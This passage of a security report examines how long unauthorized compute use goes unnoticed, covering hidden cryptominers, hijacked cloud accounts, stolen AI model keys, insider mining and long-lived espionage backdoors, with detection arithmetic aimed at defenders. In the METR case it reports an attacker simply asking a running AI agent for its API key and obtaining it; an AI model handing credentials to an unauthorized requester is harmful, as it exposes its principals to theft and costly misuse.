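Mining malware can hide a high load by falsifying the machine's own readings. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes malware that tampers with the software that reports GPU activity. An administrator who checks the GPU could see nothing unusual. An external power meter would still register the extra consumption, because falsifying the readings doesn't reduce the electricity used.

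perfctl's rootkit hides the miner but needs root access, and suspicious activity with root access can set off alerts. *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a group that gave up root access and posed as ordinary users to avoid those alerts.

Pool operators might also notice hidden mining. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil explain that more than about 100 machines mining for one wallet can look like a botnet, which may lead the pool to ban the wallet. In the criminal forums they studied, users recommended staying below 2,000 machines to balance income against how long the operation lasts. These users have a stake in the matter, but their advice suggests that they worry about detection by pools as well as by victims.

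### Whether a hidden miner is harmless

Hidden mining can be disruptive. CERT-EU describes how St Francis Xavier University in Canada shut down all its network systems in November 2018 to stop a mining attack. But CERT-EU has also seen attempts to install miners at EU institutions since at least the first half of 2017, and to its knowledge none had disruptive effects. Since little money is at stake per machine, a security team with limited time could reasonably deal with ransomware first.

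A stronger objection is that other attackers may be able to get in the same way the miner did. The intruders in the federal agency stole passwords after installing the miner and reached the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole network. In the attacks that Ahmed describes, the miner came with a tool for controlling the server remotely. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit AhsayCBS Flaws to Deploy Sandbox-Evading Python Backdoor* (2026) likewise reports miners installed alongside backdoors. Attackers can also use the victim's machine against others. JPCERT/CC's *Attacks Embedding XMRig on Compromised Servers* (2021), from Japan's computer emergency team, describes attackers who installed a miner, wiped the logs and then used the server to search for more machines to break into.

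A machine can be infected again if its administrator deletes the miner but doesn't fix the weakness that let it in. About 10% of Vollgar's victims were reinfected, which Harpaz takes as a sign that administrators often remove the malware without investigating how it got in.

Researchers are more likely to write up serious cases, so these examples don't show how often a miner comes with something worse. But the processor load looks the same whether or not it does, and even specialists can misjudge what they have found. Kaspersky's researchers found malware called StripedFly on customers' machines in August 2017 and took it for an unsuccessful miner. It earned about $10 that year and $500 the next, according to Zero Day's *Sophisticated StripedFly Spy Platform Masqueraded for Years as Crypto Miner*. After new detections in 2022, they looked again and found that it was part of a spying platform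 with more than a million victims. Kaspersky considers the miner the main reason the platform escaped detection for so long.

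## Hijacked cloud accounts and stolen AI model keys

A miner hidden on an existing server can use only that server's processors, but an intruder who controls a cloud account can rent hundreds of new machines in the victim's name within minutes. This makes the theft much larger per day, but every machine adds to a bill that someone will eventually read. People who steal access to AI models also add to a bill, though they never control a machine.

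### From a stolen login to a working miner

Intruders probably get in most often with a leaked password or access key. In nearly all the hijacked accounts Microsoft investigated, the owner hadn't turned on multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft found no sign that the attackers had guessed the passwords.

For Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers leaked cloud keys on purpose and recorded every attempt to use them. Attackers first tried a key an average of 17 minutes after the leak, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case.

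The intruders in the November 2025 campaign against AWS customers started with credentials that gave them nearly full control of each account. They checked how many machines the account could rent, then sent several "dry run" requests to create machines, which make AWS check the user's permissions without creating anything. According to AWS, this let them test an account at no cost and with less risk of detection.

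They then started mining through two services. One was Elastic Container Service (ECS), which runs containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run). The intruders set up dozens of ECS clusters, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack, and requested ten copies of a container that held a miner, each copy with 16 virtual processors. The container dated from 29 October, four days before the campaign began.

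The other service was Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out whole virtual machines. The intruders created 14 groups that add machines automatically until they reach a target. Each group had a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, so the targets totaled 280 machines. Some groups were configured for GPU machines and others for ordinary ones. The intruders used both AWS's regular machines and its spare capacity, because each has its own quota. When the groups could grow no further, the intruders created more machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

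Most of these steps leave an entry in the audit log. The logins also came from an unusual network and location, which set off alerts in GuardDuty, a monitoring service that AWS customers can turn on. AWS suggests that customers who never use dry runs should treat one as an early warning. The miners were running within ten minutes of the first access, so such a warning is unlikely to prevent the mining unless the response is automatic, but it could cut a month of mining to an hour.

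The attackers Microsoft observed worked quickly too. In one case, the attacker spent three hours creating GPU machines in one region after another, across several hijacked subscriptions. The user accounts had never created a machine before, the victim had never used GPU machines, and the regions were unusual for the victim. Microsoft says attackers have to create machines very quickly to profit, which suggests that they expect to lose the machines soon.

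Some attackers also try to hide their activity by moving the victim's subscription, along with the machines in it, into another organisation's directory that they control. This prevents the victim's administrators from seeing part of what happens there and makes it harder for investigators to work out the order of events.

Deleting the mining machines may not end the intrusion. The intruders in the AWS campaign also left behind a small program that anyone on the internet could trigger, and created a new user with full access to Amazon's email service, apparently to send phishing messages.

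### How long intruders keep a hijacked account

Reports on hijacked accounts rarely give both a start date and a detection date. For the November 2025 campaign, AWS says how fast the miners started but not how long they ran in any customer's account.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) learned from Microsoft in autumn 2024 that attackers had been mining cryptocurrency in its Microsoft cloud account. According to FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*, the attackers guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment, used it to create a second account, and mined with both. The mining cost USAID about $500,000. The agency began monitoring its cloud security alerts continuously only after the break-in.

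FedScoop doesn't say when the mining began, and the cost alone isn't enough to work it out. At $32.77 an hour, the price of the GPU machine in the Brucato and Clark case, $500,000 pays for 100 machines for a little over six days or ten machines for about two months.

Criminal cases give longer periods, but these usually cover a whole operation rather than a single account. The Record reports that a suspect in Ukraine began in 2021 by breaking into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of a large e-commerce company. Police say he then mined cryptocurrency on more than a million virtual computers. The cloud provider told Europol, the EU's police agency, about the hijacked accounts in January 2023, when the operation was between one and two years old. The provider may have noticed individual accounts much earlier.

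The same caution applies to the Nebraska man who never paid for his computing. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York says he registered numerous accounts, so losing one would not necessarily have stopped him. He used $3.5 million of computing over eight months, or more than $14,000 a day. He also deceived the providers into giving him more computing than new customers normally get.

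### Quotas, spending alerts and the monthly bill

Providers created quotas and bills to manage capacity and collect money, but both also limit the damage from a hijacked account.

A quota limits how much a theft can cost per day. An account limited to ten machines at $32.77 an hour each can lose at most about $7,900 a day. An intruder can request a larger quota, but Microsoft reviews such requests and some require a support ticket. When Microsoft's investigators suspect this kind of theft, they check early for quota increases. Intruders who lack permission to raise a quota often use up the existing quota in several regions, and their failed attempts to create more machines may also be the first sign of the theft.

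A quota can also prolong a theft, because the lower daily cost is less likely to set off a spending alert or surprise whoever reads the bill.

A spending alert limits the delay when the theft is large enough. Suppose the theft costs c dollars a day, and the owner gets an alert when unexplained spending in a month reaches A dollars. Suppose also that it takes d days for the charges to show up in the billing data and for someone to read the alert. The owner then detects the theft after A/c + d days. By that time it has cost

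c × (A/c + d) = A + c × d.

Without an alert, the owner may not discover the theft until the monthly bill arrives. If the theft starts at the beginning of a 30-day month and an accountant reads the bill at the start of the fifth day of the next month, it goes unnoticed for 34 days. The table compares waiting for the bill with using a $1,000 alert that has a half-day delay.

| Cost of the theft per day | Detected through the alert after | Loss by then | Loss if the bill reveals it after 34 days |
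|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | never | – | $680 |
| $200 | 5.5 days | $1,100 | $6,800 |
| $2,000 | 1 day | $2,000 | $68,000 |
| $20,000 | 13 hours | $11,000 | $680,000 |
| $100,000 | 12 hours | $51,000 | $3.4 million |

The smallest theft totals only $600 in a month, so it never triggers the alert. At $200 a day, most of the loss occurs before spending reaches the threshold, so a lower threshold would help. At $100,000 a day, the threshold hardly matters because nearly all the loss occurs while charges have yet to appear on the billing page or nobody has read the alert.

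Unauthorized use can go unnoticed for more than half a day. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a relative of the owners of a small tyre shop in Brazil says the shop was billed $14,000 for AI use that wasn't its own. The charges date from June 2026, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. An alert that arrives on a Friday night may go unread until Monday.

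Monthly bills limit how long unauthorized use goes unnoticed only if someone recognises the charges as unauthorized. The former Digital River employee mined from December to May, so at least four monthly bills must have arrived. His charges of roughly $300 a day may not have looked strange on a company's cloud bill. The video-game developer whose identity was stolen even paid some of the bills for the unauthorized use.

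### Stealing access to an AI model

Security companies call the use of stolen keys to AI models LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. It leaves no cryptocurrency miner or mining-pool connection for victims to find on their own systems.

Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on thefts that Mandiant investigated that year. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the thief's access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). At $100,000 a day, charges would reach $1 million in ten days.

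Mandiant contrasts these sudden charges with the gradual losses from cryptojacking. The contrast fits miners hidden on existing servers better than the AWS campaign, where the intruders tried to use each account's entire quota at once. However, a thief with a model key doesn't have to create or manage any machines. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours, or about 17 per second.

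Few individuals could use that much output, so thieves resell it. They combine stolen keys behind a gateway that sends customers' prompts to whichever account still works. Sugue describes one such service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. Because a reseller has many customers, their combined use can grow until it reaches the account's limits.

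The case with the clearest dates is an experiment described in *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security company Permiso. In June 2024 Permiso set up an AWS account as bait and configured it to record every prompt and response. On 25 June its researchers put a key to the account in a public file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Within minutes of Permiso's AWS key being exposed, people were trying to use it on Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models. AWS automatically found the exposed key the same day and emailed Permiso. Attempts to use Bedrock continued for six weeks from twelve networks. On 1 August AWS noticed the exposure again and restricted the key, but not its use of Bedrock. On 5 August one thief's requests rose into the thousands, and about 35 hours later AWS blocked the account from using Bedrock any further. Permiso counted over 75,000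 successful requests in two days, nearly all for a sexual role-playing service.

AWS blocked the misuse about 42 days after it began but only 35 hours after it became heavy. The 42 days are a poor estimate of how long an attentive owner would take to respond. AWS told The Stack that it had warned the researchers and they had chosen not to act, as the experiment required. The 35 hours are more informative because they measure how long the provider took to stop heavy use when the customer did nothing.

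The experiment also recorded prompts, which most victims' accounts don't do. None of Permiso's clients who had suffered such thefts had turned on prompt logging. A popular program for sharing stolen keys checks for prompt logging and by default won't use a key if it is on. Victims without prompt logging can still see in the audit log that someone called a model, and sometimes that the caller behaved oddly. For example, customers normally request access to a new model through the AWS website, so a request made by a program with a long-lived key is suspicious.

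### The theft from METR

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, sometimes before their release. In a security update of 31 August 2026, METR (2026) reported that an attacker had stolen one of its keys and used about $600,000 worth of AI credits in three weeks.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal EC2 machine. The researcher had made the machine reachable from the internet but required a Google login. A flaw in the software, much of which an AI model had written, silently turned off the login check, so anyone could use the system for several days.

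METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. After finding the machine, the attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, which belonged to METR's general account for publicly available models. The attacker also installed their own login key on the machine so they could come back.

METR says that the key was stolen in March and that the attacker used it over three weeks, but it doesn't give exact dates or say which day it noticed. If the use began straight after the theft, it ended between 22 March and 21 April. If the attacker kept using the key until METR cancelled it, as seems likely, the dwell time was about three weeks.

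The theft averaged about $28,600 a day, which would be hard to miss on most organisations' bills. METR had no bill for this use because the models' developer had given it free credits. The key therefore couldn't run out of money in the usual way, and at the time METR couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key.

METR's staff were also used to heavy usage, since they regularly run large evaluations that consume many tokens. From working with unreleased models, they were used to odd error messages too, including errors for exceeding an account's rate limit (the most requests it may send in a given time). Many of these errors are false alarms. Not all users of METR's internal dashboard could see when the provider was refusing requests for this reason, so a researcher who got such an error couldn't easily check whether the account really was unusually busy.

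METR eventually recognised that the large increase in use wasn't part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It revoked all the researcher's access, copied the machine's contents for investigation before shutting it down, replaced the credentials stored there and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also alerted the AI company concerned, which suggests the company hadn't recognised the theft first. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings and searched independently for signs of a wider break-in. METR concluded that the attacker had taken only the one key.

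METR then clarified its rules on keeping its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and began requiring a security review before researchers put an application on the public internet. It added spending alerts to keys where possible, widened its monitoring and worked to remove false alarms. It has since set up monitoring for unusual use of keys, made credentials expire sooner and hired a head of security.

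No sensitive data was lost, and METR didn't have to pay for the credits. An organisation that pays for its own use would have taken a serious loss over the same three weeks, but it might also have noticed sooner because it would have received an invoice.

### Small budgets and irregular ones

Another theft in early 2026 was larger per day than the METR one but much shorter. A three-developer startup in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Between 11 and 12 February, someone used its API key to make $82,314 worth of requests to Google's Gemini models, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the developers asked Google to reduce the bill but said it hadn't offered to.

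Over two full days, the theft averaged about $41,000 a day, less than one and a half times the METR figure, but it was far more visible to the account holder. The startup normally spent about $6 a day, so the theft multiplied its spending by nearly 7,000. METR's normal use was large and varied with its evaluations.

A little statistics helps to explain why this matters so much. Suppose an organisation's daily spending goes up and down around a stable average with a standard deviation of σ dollars, which measures the typical size of the swings. A theft of c dollars a day clearly stands out on a single day if c is more than about 3σ. Averaged over n days, the random swings shrink to σ/√n, so a steady theft stands out after roughly

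n = (3σ/c)² days.

A theft of $28,600 a day takes about one day to detect when the standard deviation of spending is $10,000, and about 27 days when it is $50,000. Detection takes 25 times as long when spending varies five times as much.

These standard deviations are only illustrative, and the formula is probably too optimistic for an organisation like METR. It assumes that each day's spending is independent of the day before, but a large evaluation can keep spending high for days or weeks, so someone who sees three weeks of high spending could easily attribute it to one project. The formula also assumes that somebody checks the figures every day.

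Two cases from Google's developer forum involve similar sums and small accounts, but the misuse lasted very different lengths of time. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer describes a project that had been idle since November 2025. Charges were zero from 25 to 27 April 2026 and rose sharply on 28 April. Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards. *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* describes another developer's project, in which Google flagged suspicious activity on 25 April.

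The other victim, in *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, posted in December 2025 about a $6,909 bill that had built up over about a month. The victim had created the key during a Google training session. Someone made more than a billion requests with it, but the provider refused 99% of them with the error code for too many requests, so the charges averaged only about $230 a day. If every request had succeeded at the same average price, the bill would have been around $690,000, although many of the requests were probably retries of ones that had just failed.

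The rate limit saved the victim a lot of money, but it may have delayed detection by keeping the daily charges low. The refused requests were a much clearer signal than the charges, since a key made for a training session would rarely be used to send a billion requests. But refused requests cost nothing, so an owner who watched only the spending wouldn't have seen them. METR had a similar problem when its dashboard didn't show refused requests to everyone.

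A small budget therefore leads to fast detection only if the theft adds steep charges and a person or automated system is watching for them. In several of Mandiant's incidents, the victim had never turned on the AI service that the thieves used, so any charge for it, however small, should have raised suspicion.

These forum posts are self-reported, and people are more likely to post about a frightening bill than one they caught at $50, so the posts probably overstate the typical loss. They also leave out victims who haven't yet noticed the unauthorized use, and these are likely to be organisations with large AI bills.

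Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls while checking the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the theft was costing the victim. An attacker who can see that page could also learn what the victim normally spends and keep the theft within the usual variation. That would have allowed the thief a few dollars a day at the startup in Mexico, but it would allow thousands at an organisation whose AI spending routinely swings by $50,000.

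## Employees, students and contractors who misuse their access

Insiders already have a login, and colleagues expect to see them using it, whereas an outsider with a stolen key has to avoid looking out of place. *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Board Office of Inspector General, defines insiders as employees, contractors and consultants who have or once had authorised access. The former Digital River employee therefore counts as one. He had resigned in February 2020, about ten months before he began mining on the company's AWS account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota.

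### Why a valid login delays detection

Many security alerts detect logins from unusual places, as some did in the November 2025 campaign against AWS customers. An employee who signs in from their own desk won't trigger one. The programs they run may still look unusual, but research computers routinely run unusual programs.

Suppose a research cluster (linked computers shared by many people) has 1,000 users, one of whom is mining cryptocurrency. An automated check flags 95% of miners and 1% of honest users each week. It will flag about ten honest users along with the miner, so each flagged account has only about a 9% chance of being the miner's. Someone then has to ask the flagged users what they are doing, and most researchers can give a plausible answer.

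A researcher mined bitcoins on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), one supercomputing centre noticed strange behaviour in his account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection and checked whether someone had taken over the account. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes himself as part of his research.

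Staff later determined that the processes were mining bitcoins, and the centre warned the other NSF supercomputing centres. One of them found that he had been mining there too, from his home and office computers in another state. His own university then searched its machines and found that he had used them to mine Litecoin. Only the first centre had noticed anything unprompted, and the other two institutions found the mining once they knew whose account to check.

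He mined about 78 bitcoins, each using an estimated $1,950 worth of computing. The memorandum doesn't include the date the mining started, so how long it went unnoticed is unknown.

Some insiders can also change the safeguards meant to catch them. A communications analyst at the US Federal Reserve Board ran bitcoin software on one of the Board's servers. SiliconANGLE's *Former Federal Reserve employee fined for mining bitcoin at work* (2017) dates this to between March 2012 and June 2014, or 26 to 28 months. According to *Statement of Mark Bialek, Inspector General* (Bialek, 2017), the analyst had access to the server for his job and changed some of its security settings so that he could also reach it from home. Bialek doesn't explain there how the Board noticed.

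When officials confronted the analyst, he denied knowing about the software. He later deleted it remotely, so he evidently still had access to the server after the Board told him of its suspicions. Forensic analysis confirmed his involvement despite the deletion. The supercomputing centre was more careful and cut the researcher's connection before questioning him.

Employers may also be reluctant to watch their own staff. In November 2016, ten days after the analyst pleaded guilty, the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general recommended an agency-wide strategy against insider threats to sensitive unclassified information. The recommendation was still open in July 2026. The inspector general found that the Board had four separate security programmes and nobody in charge of insider risk as a whole. An outside company found that the Board's academic culture made staff see insider-risk warning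 systems as punitive or unnecessary. The recent incidents that the inspector general describes involve leaked information rather than stolen compute, but the same reluctance would presumably help a miner go unnoticed.

### Mining on the employer's machines

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and support software. He put cryptocurrency mining code on two of its supercomputers in January and February, and CSIRO discovered it in February, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers*. The code therefore went unnoticed for at most two months.

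CSIRO seems to have first noticed a contractor's cryptocurrency mining through its effect on the machines. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) reports that CSIRO detected a "serious impairment" of its infrastructure and immediately called the police. The contractor had mined about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency and cost CSIRO at least A$76,000 in computing meant for work such as medical research and climate modelling. Even on a machine that is always busy, mining can be noticed when it takes processor time from other jobs and disrupts them.

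During an internal investigation at Digital River, reviewers noticed unusual AWS fees and traced the activity to the miner's internet address, according to *Cryptojacking Scandal* (2025). That article is a repost from CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, and is a weaker source than a court record. It puts the miner's earnings at $5,895, which is less than the prosecutors' figure.

He had run the mining programs between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. This would have avoided the daytime hours when colleagues used the account, but AWS charges for machines at night too. The schedule might even have helped an investigator, because a company's ordinary computing is unlikely to start every evening and stop every morning.

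Students have also mined on university machines. In early 2014 someone used Harvard's Odyssey research cluster to mine dogecoin, another cryptocurrency. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*, the university's research computing office told users that the operation had consumed "significant resources" to enter a mining contest. The office permanently barred the person from its facilities. The newspaper does not report how long the mining lasted or how the office noticed it. Soon afterwards Felix (2014), the student newspaper of Imperial College London, reported that a student there had mined dogecoin late at night on desktop computers.

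There are few or no public cases of staff diverting AI processors, but this is only weak evidence that it seldom happens. At a company that trains AI models, an employee's private experiment could look much like an assigned one, and a manager who discovered it might well only reprimand the employee.

### Machines that employees bring in

Some insiders bring their own computers to work and mine cryptocurrency with the employer's electricity. This is a borderline case of unauthorized compute use, since the employer pays for the power but doesn't own the processors. A colleague may also see the extra hardware, a risk that someone who mines on an existing server doesn't face.

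In December 2021 the facilities director of Cohasset, a town in Massachusetts, found electrical wires, temporary ductwork and numerous computers during a routine inspection of the town's combined middle and high school. He or she asked the town's IT director, who recognised a cryptocurrency mining operation. That is the police account, as given in WBUR's *Cohasset man charged with hiding crypto mining operation in school crawl space* (2023), but Data Center Dynamics, a trade news site, reports that a janitor noticed the equipment.

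The machines had been running for 230 days, since 28 April, and had used $17,492.57 worth of electricity, or about $76 a day. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is a constant draw of about 21 kilowatts, as much as fourteen ordinary space heaters. WHDH, a Boston television station, reports that the machines probably ran around the clock.

Some of the eleven machines sat inside picnic coolers with ducts that carried their heat outdoors. The ducts were among the things that looked out of place, but a little extra warmth or noise might not have seemed strange, because the crawl space was next to the boiler room.

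The town had already detected and stopped the mining, but investigators took three months to identify a suspect, the town's assistant facilities director. He had been with the facilities director when police first came to see the equipment, and he denied knowing why it was there. Police later found receipts in his name for coolers, ducts and other items like those in the crawl space. He pleaded not guilty. When someone misuses a valid login, investigators often know who owns the account from the start but are unsure whether the work was permitted.

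A technical manager at the wind-farm company Nordex in the Netherlands connected three cryptocurrency mining rigs and two Helium nodes (small wireless gateways that also earn cryptocurrency) to his employer's network. He plugged the rigs into the company's router at a substation and put the Helium nodes inside wind turbines (Cluley, 2025, *Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine*). Presumably, few colleagues go to either place.

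The equipment ran for 98 days, from 16 August to 22 November 2022. Nordex discovered it in the aftermath of an unrelated cyberattack, according to Scottish Construction Now's *And finally… it'll blow over*. A company recovering from an attack has good reason to check everything connected to its network, so the manager may have been unlucky. In 2025, a Dutch court sentenced him to 120 hours of community service and ordered him to pay Nordex €4,155.65 in damages.

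### What gave the misuse away

| Case | Start | End | Scale | What revealed it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | March 2012 | June 2014 | One server | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSF supercomputers | Unknown | Unknown | 78 bitcoins; over $152,000 of computing | Strange account behaviour and an open foreign connection | One supercomputing centre |
| Harvard | Unknown | Early 2014 | Part of a research cluster | Unknown | Unknown |
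| CSIRO | January 2018 | February 2018 | Two supercomputers; at least A$76,000 of computing | Impaired systems | CSIRO |
| Digital River | December 2020 | May 2021 | Over $45,000 of AWS charges | Unusual fees, then an internet address | Internal reviewers |
| Cohasset school | 28 April 2021 | 14 December 2021 | 11 machines; about $17,500 of electricity | Wires, ducts and computers in a crawl space | Facilities director or janitor |
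| Nordex | 16 August 2022 | 22 November 2022 | Three mining rigs and two Helium nodes | Discovery after an unrelated cyberattack | Nordex |

The end dates mark different events. At Cohasset and Nordex, the equipment ran until somebody found it. The Digital River dates cover only the mining, so if the company reviewed its fees after May 2021, the dwell time was longer than the mining period.

In three of the cases, the people involved offered an explanation or a denial when asked. Asking the user is a natural first step when the login is valid, but the employer has little reason to rely on the answer without checking it against something else, such as a list of approved jobs.

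More expensive misuse mostly ended sooner. CSIRO lost at least US$950 a day for two months or less. Digital River's charges of roughly $300 a day ran for four to six months, and the Cohasset machines used $76 of electricity a day for seven and a half months. The Federal Reserve Board's single server, which probably cost the least per day, ran bitcoin software for more than two years. Nordex is the exception, since mining there caused damages of about €42 a day and lasted only 98 days, but its staff had a separate reason to look. This pattern is what one would expect if the detection rate rises with the size of the theft, but it rests on only five cases, and some of the losses are for computing while others are only for electricity.

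Employers discovered the misuse differently in each of the five cases where the trigger is known: through a network connection, poor performance, a bill, an inspection and a clean-up after another attack. No public account of these cases attributes the discovery to endpoint detection, although the supercomputing centre may well have had an automated alert about the foreign connection. Heat and noise didn't directly lead to any of the discoveries either.

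Security records still matter, because bills and colleagues can prompt an investigation without any security software but are seldom enough to complete one. Digital River learned from the fees that something was wrong, but it needed an internet address to find out who was responsible. The Federal Reserve Board used forensic analysis to identify the person responsible. The second supercomputing centre could review what the researcher had been running only because it had records of it.

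### What prosecuted cases can show

Endpoint detection exposed none of the five cases, but five are too few to show that it rarely catches insiders who misuse compute. If it caught 45% of them, the chance that it would catch none of five chosen at random would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The five cases can therefore rule out only that it catches most insiders, and even that would require a random sample.

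The sample is far from random. An employee who runs up large charges over several months is much more likely to be prosecuted than one whose cryptocurrency miner is flagged on the first evening, who will probably get a reprimand instead.

Court records could greatly understate how often security tools catch insiders. In a made-up example, security tools catch 70 of 100 insiders within days, and bills or colleagues reveal the other 30 after months. If 2% of the first group and 30% of the second end up in court, there would be 1.4 court cases from the first group for every 9 from the second. Anyone who relied on court records would conclude that security tools catch about 13% of insiders, when the true figure is 70%.

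Some cases also never reach court. The NSF Office of Inspector General didn't find enough evidence of unauthorized access to justify a criminal prosecution, even though neither centre allowed bitcoin mining. The researcher instead agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service. His case is public because a government inspector wrote it up, and the Harvard case is public because a student newspaper obtained an internal email. Dismissals at private companies are less likely to become public because there is usually no inspector general or student newspaper to report them.

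The public record, like published dwell times, leaves out insiders whom nobody has noticed. The cases show that an insider can mine cryptocurrency for months or years at an organisation with professional IT staff, but they don't show how often this happens or which alarm works best.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers use false identities to get hired, often for remote jobs, and the employer then gives them a real login. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, these workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, almost nine times the overall median of 14. If the chance of detection were the same every day, it would be about 0.6% per day, and roughly one worker in eight would still be undetected after a year.

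These workers want wages and access to the employer's systems, not computing power. A worker who does the job competently costs the employer only a salary, so no rising bill or overloaded machine draws attention. The 122 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long an insider could use large amounts of compute unnoticed. They may be a better guide to misuse that barely affects the load or the bill.

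Mandiant's headline figures give the sources of detection only for all cases together and for ransomware, so they don't show how employers usually find these workers. Mandiant advises employers to search actively for unusual identity behaviour among both employees and remote contractors, and to give each person no more access than the job requires. For example, an employer might compare where an account signs in from with where its owner is supposed to live. A malware scan could easily find nothing, because the worker can do a great deal with the tools the employer supplied.

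Mandiant's espionage cases had the same median, 122 days, even though most spies have to break in before they can pass as legitimate users.

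## Malware and spies that stay for months or years

Spies want to avoid notice so they can keep reading a victim's email and files for as long as possible. The espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all its cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed that year, up from 8% in 2024.

Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average. If the chance of detection were the same every day, the median would be about 272 days, more than twice the median of 122 days for espionage as a whole.

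### The BRICKSTORM backdoor

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder get back into a system without the owner's knowledge. Google first described it in April 2024 (Paganini, 2025, *Google warns of Brickstorm backdoor targeting U.S. legal and tech sectors*). An intruder can use it to run commands, copy files and relay traffic through the infected machine, so that connections to the victim's other systems come from inside the network. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, attribute the intrusions to groups with suspected links to China. The American victims they describe include law firms, technology companies and suppliers of software or outsourced services.

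The intruders prefer to install BRICKSTORM on appliances, which are devices or ready-made virtual machines, such as firewalls or storage systems, that a manufacturer supplies for one job. The owner usually can't install endpoint detection on an appliance. Many organisations also leave appliances out of their equipment lists and central logs, so the security team may not be monitoring them in any other way.

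The intruders often moved from the appliances to VMware virtualization systems. These depend on a hypervisor, software that lets one physical server run many virtual machines. Endpoint detection software inside a virtual machine can't monitor the hypervisor underneath it, and often can't run on the hypervisor itself.

Yoder and colleagues don't say how each intrusion was first detected. Some organisations found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for patterns typical of its code. In several cases the intruders had already removed it from the live system, and only the backups showed it had been there.

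In another case, an investigation by the security company Volexity began with unusual network traffic from a Linux-based virtual appliance, according to VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*. Volexity discovered the intrusion in September 2025 and concluded that the intruders had been inside for at least 18 months (The Hacker News, 2026), which means they arrived by about March 2024.

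The intruders in that case returned after the first clean-up. They used stolen administrator credentials to connect to the victim's firewall, restored their remote access and put malware on another storage device. Volexity then found that they had also infected a firewall at the company that managed the victim's IT, which was probably how they first reached the victim. In one of Mandiant's cases, intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months later.

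The 393-day average is probably too low, since it covers only intrusions found by September 2025. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least another two years. Many of the intrusions had also outlasted the victims' logs, so investigators may have dated the start of some too late. But Yoder and colleagues don't say how many cases the average covers, and if there were only a few, one or two very long ones could have raised it substantially.

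### Research databases at medical institutions

The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) uses REDCap, a program for building research databases and surveys. UNMC's *Notice of REDCap data security incident* (2026) says the university learned in February 2026 of a flaw that could let outsiders into the program. It immediately took REDCap offline and brought in consultants. On 18 February, their investigation found unauthorized access between 20 September 2023 and 3 February 2026.

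Those dates are 867 days apart, but it isn't clear how much of that time the intruder spent in the system. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, understands the dates to mean that someone exploited the flaw on 20 September 2023 and that access remained possible until 3 February 2026. If so, the intruder may have entered only once. UNMC couldn't determine whether anyone had looked at personal information.

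UNMC probably shut the intruder out when it took the program offline because of the flaw, about two weeks before it learned of the intrusion. Containment usually comes after detection. The dwell time was 882 days, counted up to the discovery on 18 February.

Other medical research institutions in North America had spies on their REDCap servers around the same time. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached North American research institutions via REDCap servers* dates that campaign from September 2023 to at least November 2025 and says the intruders went undetected for more than a year. UNMC's notice doesn't name an intruder, so the matching start month may be a coincidence.

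Google's researchers uncovered the campaign and notified the affected organisations. Columbia University's *Important Security Update* says the attacker waited more than a year before using stolen credentials to set up a hidden rule that forwarded emails containing certain keywords. The rule needed no malware and looked like ordinary IT administration, according to UT Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab*.

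### Ebury

Ebury is criminal malware that infects OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely, and steals login credentials. In 2024 the security company ESET reported that Ebury had compromised about 400,000 servers since 2009 and that more than 100,000 were still compromised in late 2023.

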